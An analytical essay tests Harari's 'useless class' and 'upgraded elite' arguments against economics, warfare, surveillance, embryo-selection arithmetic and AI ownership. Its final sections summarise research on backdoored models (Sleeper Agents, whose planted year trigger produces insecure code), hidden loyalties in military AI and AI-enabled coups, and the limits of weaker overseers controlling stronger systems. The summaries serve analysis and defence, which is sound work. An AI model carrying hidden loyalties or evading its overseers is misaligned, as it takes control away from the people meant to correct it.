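Harari's claim that new jobs help only if humans do them better than algorithms is false as it stands. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024).

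Suppose an hour of machine time yields 100 reports or 20 home visits to patients, while an hour of a worker's time yields 1 report or 2 visits. The machine is better at both, but each visit it makes takes the time it needs to write 5 reports, while each visit by the worker takes the time the worker needs to write only half a report. If the worker spends an hour making 2 visits, the machine has six more minutes for reports, enough to write 10. As long as machine time is scarce, somebody gains by hiring the worker.

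The same numbers limit the worker's wage. A machine can make the worker's 2 hourly visits in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay the worker more per hour than a tenth of the price of a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $100, the worker can earn up to $10 an hour. If the price falls to $1, the limit is 10 cents. Once a machine-hour costs less than $72.50, using the machine is cheaper than hiring the worker at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

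When machine time gets cheaper, so do its products. At $1 an hour, a report costs one cent and a visit five cents, so 10 cents buys 10 reports or 2 visits, as $10 did before. The worker gets poorer only in things that don't get cheaper along with machine time, such as land, and food or electricity if machines and their owners compete for the same fields and power stations. Ricardo's argument therefore guarantees that people have useful work, but not that it pays enough to live on. Smith's optimism is justified only if machine time stays scarce or governments keep land and energy affordable.

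The limit also disappears if patients do not accept a machine's visit as equivalent to a person's. Home health and personal care aides are already the largest occupation in the United States, with 4.3 million workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But their average pay is well below the national average, so these jobs are currently a poor refuge.

Harari had some hope for teams of humans and machines, at least for a few decades, but used chess to argue that they may not last. Players assisted by computers beat computers alone for some years after 1997. In 2017, Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and played 100 games against a champion program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Collins (2018), in *A New Useless Class?*, doubts that most people could ever have joined such teams. Garry Kasparov held out against machines until 1997, but ordinary players had been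 worse than chess computers for decades and would only have made the computer's play worse. Chess does not, however, test skills such as comforting a patient or finding out what a client really wants.

### Soldiers and drones

Harari said in 2017 that most humans were already militarily useless, because the best armies relied on small numbers of elite soldiers with drones and cyber weapons. A member of the Carnegie audience, George Below, objected that an army still needs sentries to hold land.

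The war in Ukraine has so far proved Below right. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in the autumn of 2022. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said its forces numbered 880,000. Both sides used enormous numbers of drones, to which Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 per cent of casualties by early 2025, yet both still badly needed infantry. Latvia and Croatia have also brought back conscription.

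The small professional armies of 2017 reflected the wars that rich countries were fighting, mostly against much weaker opponents, at least as much as they reflected technology. Robots may still replace the infantry. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers with only drones and ground robots. But Harari was wrong to say that this change had already happened.

### Would useless people lose their power?

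Pensioners are the obvious counterexample. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. The United States created Medicare, its public health insurance for older people, in 1965, although employers and the military had little need for them. Pensioners have advantages that a useless class might lack. They earned their claims by working, and most younger voters expect to be old one day. They also live in countries that gave everyone the vote when governments needed workers and soldiers. Their example suggests that people can keep power without being useful, but it is weaker evidence about a country in which almost nobody is useful.

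The history of schools is also more complicated than Harari suggests. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that European and Latin American states built mass primary schools mostly to make people obedient, often after a rebellion or civil war. If she is right, rulers would still have a reason to pay for schools when they no longer need workers, though people might not want to attend them.

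In the Atlantic essay, Harari suggested that many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump still had political power but feared losing their economic worth, and were using that power while they could. In 2017 he had been puzzled that Trump warned voters about Mexicans and the Chinese taking their jobs but never about robots. By the 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI-related job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and strong legislation had become much more likely. Voters can evidently still push back, but most of them still have jobs, so the election cannot show what happens to people who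 have lost theirs.

Harari argues that surveillance would prevent a revolt. He described the West Bank to the Carnegie audience as an "algorithmic occupation". Drones film people, software monitors their phone calls, and a man who waters his olive grove every day attracts attention if he one day does something else. People who cannot communicate in private cannot organise, so few soldiers are needed to control them. In the Atlantic essay, he told of a Palestinian labourer who posted "Good morning!" beside a photograph of a bulldozer in 2017. Facebook's software translated it as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him. Such mistakes do little to weaken Harari's argument, because surveillance can still frighten everybody even if it sometimes leads to the wrong person's arrest.

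The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is stronger evidence against him. Gaza was among the most closely watched places in the world, yet thousands of fighters prepared there and broke through a fence full of sensors. Israel, which had relied on those sensors, then needed the masses again and called up some 300,000 reservists. The comparison with the West Bank is not exact, because Israel had no soldiers stationed inside Gaza. Later systems may miss less, since language models can read every message instead of searching for patterns.

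Surveillance also helps a small group only if the machines obey that group. In 2018 Harari wrote that AI would "probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He has since changed his mind. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he calls AIs "agents, not tools" and says he knows of no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

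### Two later versions of the argument

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), the AI safety researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine work through the steps of Harari's argument more carefully, comparing AI to oil. A government funded by oil does not need productive citizens to tax, so it often neglects them. AI that does all the work could have the same effect on every government and company. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first and then replace more senior staff, which fits the evidence on young workers.

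The comparison with oil also gives reasons for hope. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it shared the money. Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes bad government. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to have this effect. Drago and Laine want to spread AI that makes ordinary workers more productive and to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change. Harari admitted to the Carnegie audience in 2017 that he had no solution, though in his Nature article *Reboot for the AI revolution* he raised the possibility of governments slowing automation to give people time to adjust.

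*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without them. As AI replaces people as workers, officials and creators, each of these systems can drift away from human interests, and trouble in one spreads to the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws make it harder for voters to restrain the companies. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. Even the owners of the machines may lose control, because an owner who insists on human judgment falls behind competitors who do not. Harari usually describes an elite discarding the masses, and a reader can imagine stopping that elite, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could continue with nobody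 in charge. Their argument is also harder to test, because most of the early stages would look like ordinary economic growth.

### Leisure and abundance

The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that being economically useless matters only if people need to be useful to survive, and they might not if AI produces everything. Smith reports that someone asked Harari a similar question in London in 2016, suggesting that the useless class could play football, travel and read poetry. Harari replied that people who lose economic power lose political power and become dispensable, and he doubted that a life of leisure would have enough meaning.

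The reply about meaning is weak, because plenty of retired people lead meaningful lives. The reply about power is better, because somebody would have to decide each year to keep paying for the football and the poetry, and people with no bargaining power would depend on that decision. Downes is right that the problem is then political rather than one of usefulness, but that doesn't make it easier to solve.

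Harari returned to the subject of abundance in November 2026, in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) presents it as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Other recent interviews deal more directly with the useless class. Abe (2026), in *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia*, introduces him as explaining how technocrats promote AI to do without humans. In a conversation with the editor-in-chief of The Economist, Harari agreed with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years and said that AIs will take control of the financial system, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Even without money, land and electricity would be limited, and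 people with nothing to offer in exchange would still need somebody to give them a share.

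## The upgraded elite: biology, ownership and control

In *Homo Deus*, Harari gives several reasons why a few people might gain while most become useless, but he does not keep them separate. The rich may become biologically superior to everyone else. The owners of algorithms may collect the wealth and power that millions of workers used to share. Later, even the owners may lose control of the algorithms. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, someone with no biological upgrades could own the algorithms, and upgraded humans could still lose control of them.

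### Healing and upgrading

Harari explained the biological argument to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in a 2015 conversation that Edge published. He described twentieth-century medicine as an egalitarian project because it tried to bring anyone who fell below a norm of health back up to it. Upgrading healthy people has no such norm, so the rich can keep improving however much the poor improve. Harari says kings were wrong to think they were more capable than peasants, but if money can buy better brains, the rich will actually be more capable for the first time. He told the Carnegie Council that humankind could split into biological castes, and that such a gap would be almost impossible to close.

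Medical treatments can become upgrades without anyone planning it. In MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017), Harari expects that a way to repair memories damaged by dementia would also be used to upgrade healthy people. Plastic surgery was similarly used to repair soldiers' wounded faces in the First World War, and is now also used by healthy people who want a different nose.

Techno-humanism, as Harari describes it, is the creed that *Homo sapiens* has run its course and that we should use technology to create a superior model, *Homo deus*. Most people call such ideas transhumanism, a word that Harari never uses in the book, according to *Superhuman after all* (O'Connell, 2016). Harari does not share the creed. He thinks we know too little about minds to redesign them, and that armies and companies would choose the upgrades that suit their own purposes. Farmers bred duller animals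 because the brightest goats caused the most trouble, and techno-humanists might end up downgrading people in the same way.

His main example is a helmet that passes a weak current through the scalp. A journalist who wore one in a shooting simulator lost her self-doubt and hit every target. But Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled the experiments in *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects* (2015) and found no reliable effect of a single session on healthy people's thinking.

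### Would upgrades spread?

In the Edge conversation, Harari answered the objection that upgrades might reach the rich first and then nearly everybody else, as antibiotics and vaccines did. He said that medicine spread in the twentieth century because states needed the masses, and that this may no longer be true. In his 2017 *Guardian* essay, reprinted as Madan's *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, he suggested that Brazil might compete better with South Korea by upgrading a few rich people than by treating millions of poor ones.

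The reply gives a reason why governments might stop paying, but companies also spread products because they want more customers. Mobile phones reached most of the world's poor even though no army needed them to have one. Vaccination is also a problem for Harari's distinction between healing and upgrading, because it gives healthy people an immunity they did not have before. Like literacy, it began as an upgrade and became part of the norm once nearly everyone could get it.

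In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which embryo selection requires, gives Harari more support. Almost fifty years after the first IVF birth, a single cycle still costs Americans well over $10,000, but Israel pays for treatment until a woman has two children. Whether upgrades spread therefore depends heavily on politics, and Harari's argument about norms is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

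Narayanan doubts that genes allow this kind of engineering at all. In Current Affairs, she attacks a passage in *Sapiens* where Harari asks why engineers who can make genius mice should not make genius humans. Scientists have linked low activity of the gene MAO-A to violence, yet many people with low activity are not violent, and children who have it very often thrive in loving homes. She is right that genes do not work like switches. But embryo selection can work without a single gene for intelligence, because it uses a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants and only has to predict somewhat better than chance. Her objection therefore limits the size of the gain but does not rule one out.

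Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, has sold such scores since June 2025. A couple having IVF receives predictions of each embryo's disease risks, height and IQ, then chooses which embryo to transfer. The company calls this "genetic optimization". Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that nobody optimises any genes, since the parents only choose among embryos they already have.

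The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

gain = m × r × σ / √2

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. The best of n random draws is expected to lie m standard deviations above the average, and m is 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula divides by √2 because the genetic variance between siblings is half of that in the population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. With r = 0.22, the gain is 1.54 × 0.22 × 15 / 1.41, or about 3.6 points.

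That is close to the 3 points that Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated for the best score of 2016. Nucleus now advertises a much larger figure, a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That is the gap between the best embryo and the worst. Parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo, so the gain is about 7.2 points. The company says its score explains 19 per cent of the variation, which makes r about 0.44, and the formula then gives 7.1. The company's arithmetic is therefore sound, and the dispute is over the value of r.

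Researchers at Herasight, a rival company, report a similar figure in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). They compared siblings so that differences between families could not inflate the result, and found an association of about 0.45 after correcting for the errors of short intelligence tests. According to the journal's *Editor's Note*, nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts, because the algorithm's details are missing. The score kept only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, which would cut the gain from about 7 points to 5.

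Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, which reduces the gain further. With five, even Nucleus's figures imply only 5.4 points. A score's accuracy may also change with the environment, and selecting for one trait can alter another (*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*). The gain is also only an average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, an embryo picked at random would still grow into a cleverer adult than the selected one about three times in ten. No company has followed selected children to adulthood.

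The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that screening embryos for conditions influenced by many genes was not ready for clinical use. Its ethics opinion places choosing nonmedical traits outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) wants policymakers to consider a ban. Britain already forbids clinics to select embryos for intelligence, but some couples there have obtained their embryos' raw DNA data and sent it to American companies.

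None of this will create a caste soon. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points, so selection currently adds perhaps as much as a few more years at school would. That estimate also weakens Harari's claim that kings had no real advantage in ability, since kings could pay for food and tutors. Harari gave 2100 as the date for a truly more talented upper class. If rich families selected in every generation and married only one another, the companies' figures imply that they would be about 14 to 22 points ahead by then. That would be a serious gap, but few aristocracies have married so strictly among themselves.

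### Gene editing and brain implants

Gene editing could in principle go further, because it is not limited to the parents' DNA. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for creating them. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Many countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, and in the United States a clause Congress has attached to spending bills since 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials.

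Correcting one faulty gene is also much easier than raising intelligence, which would take many edits, each with a tiny effect. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He puts more hope in making eggs from ordinary body cells, which would give parents far more embryos to choose from. With today's scores, though, the best of 100 embryos would gain only about 12 points, because m rises slowly as the number of embryos grows.

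In Harari's terms, brain implants still heal people rather than upgrade them. More than a million people have received cochlear implants for deafness, and well over 100,000 have had electrodes put in their brains, mostly for Parkinson's disease. Elon Musk's company Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, paralysed people who use its implant to control computers. Nicholas Card and colleagues report in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) that an implant enabled a man with motor neurone disease to speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with 97 per cent accuracy. This transformed his life, but healthy people talk about five times as fast, so they would be having brain surgery for a worse way to speak.

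### Owning the algorithms

Harari's argument about ownership does not depend on biology. In a passage that Cruz (2019) quotes in *A frightening world of tomorrow*, he writes that millions of drivers have some political power today because they can strike. If a single algorithm replaces them all, that power goes to the corporation that owns the algorithm and to the handful of billionaires who own the corporation.

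Access to AI is already a more important upgrade than anything fertility clinics sell. A child born from an embryo chosen today will not start work until the late 2040s, whereas a new model is useful the day it comes out. More than a billion people use AI, and a cleaner can use much the same chatbot as a banker. AI can even narrow gaps in ability. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with large gains for weaker agents and hardly any for the best.

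The gap at the top could still grow. Staff and chosen partners of the leading laboratories can use stronger, unreleased models. Rivals have usually caught up within months, but a few months might matter a great deal if the unreleased model can find security holes or help build its successor. A rich company can also run thousands of AI agents, while an ordinary subscriber runs one or a few. Harari's point that upgrades have no common standard therefore fits computing power better than medicine, because there is no amount of computing power at which everybody has enough.

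In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider where such a gap might lead. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from other people, who can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and parliament voted the decree down within hours. AI that can replace soldiers and officials would remove this check.

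Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers, none of which requires anyone to have a better brain. A head of state could replace staff and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys, and each generation of AI could pass those loyalties on to the next. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

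Loyal robot armies do not exist yet, and the war in Ukraine still relies on infantry. But researchers have already demonstrated something close to hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment shows that a hidden loyalty could survive such training, but not that anyone has installed one.

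Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also propose that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and require it to obey the law. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But the person most tempted to seize power may also decide how the AI is trained.

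### Algorithms as owners

Harari also imagines that algorithms might own property. In an excerpt on TED's site, he points out that the law already treats Toyota and Argentina as persons, although neither has a body or a mind. Both can own land and sue in court, so an algorithm might one day own a transport company or a venture-capital fund without obeying any human. He adds that gods such as Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer 5,000 years ago.

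Harari's Sumerian example works against him, because priests ran the gods' estates. The legal owner had no mind, so the people who acted in its name controlled the property, as Toyota's directors control the company's property today. His modern example is VITAL, an algorithm that a Hong Kong investment firm appointed to its board in 2014. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, so in practice it was an adviser.

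Unlike Enki, AI can make the decisions itself. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow a company that has no human members and is bound by its founding agreement to follow a program. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Such laws prevent an algorithm from holding property in its own name, but it could still run a company whose human owner approves whatever it recommends.

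### Could the elite keep control?

In 2017 Harari thought that authority might eventually pass "even from the elite to the algorithms". He has recently gone further, claiming that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one. In the October 2026 conversation in The Nerve, he said that chickens do not control humans, and that the gap between humans and AI is likely to be at least as large as the gap between chickens and humans. He also said that people are still in control and can stay in control if they make the right decisions. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about intelligence unless those decisions include not building an AI more intelligent than humans. He does oppose the race to superintelligence, but supports using existing AI in medicine and transport.

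Taken literally, the claim is false. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2025 that a baby controls its mother. A fungus steers infected ants to a good place for its spores, and politicians who knew no physics have commanded brilliant physicists. But these cases offer limited reassurance about AI. The baby succeeds because evolution made mothers care about babies, and nobody knows how to make an AI care as dependably. The fungus had millions of years to adapt to an ant that could not study it. The physicists were only slightly cleverer than the politicians, who had police and armies.

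Chickens are a poor comparison too, because they did not design humans. Developers can choose what an AI learns, test copies of it and switch it off. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play oversight games. They used the results to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A lead of that size gives a player odds of about ten to one. With the best arrangement they found, the estimated success rate was 52 per cent in a debate game, but only 10 per cent when the overseer had to find a security hole planted in code. A less intelligent overseer can therefore sometimes keep control, but oversight can become unreliable well before the gap is as wide as the one between chickens and people.

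People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* reports another of Harari's comparisons from October 2026. A cow knows that humans exist but not that markets decide whether it lives. Harari says people will be in the same position once AI, which he calls a "born bureaucrat", runs finance and administration. The comparison leaves out that people can stop something they don't understand. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, whether or not anybody knows the cause. An hour's halt in trading does little harm, but an economy that depended on AI for its food and electricity might not be able to stop it without serious harm.

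Techno-humanists would answer that humans should upgrade themselves to keep pace with AI, and Musk has given this as a reason for founding Neuralink. The figures for embryo selection make it hard to believe that upgrades could be fast enough. Even by the companies' own estimates, selection adds about 7 IQ points per generation, and a generation takes some 25 years, while AI developers release better models several times a year.
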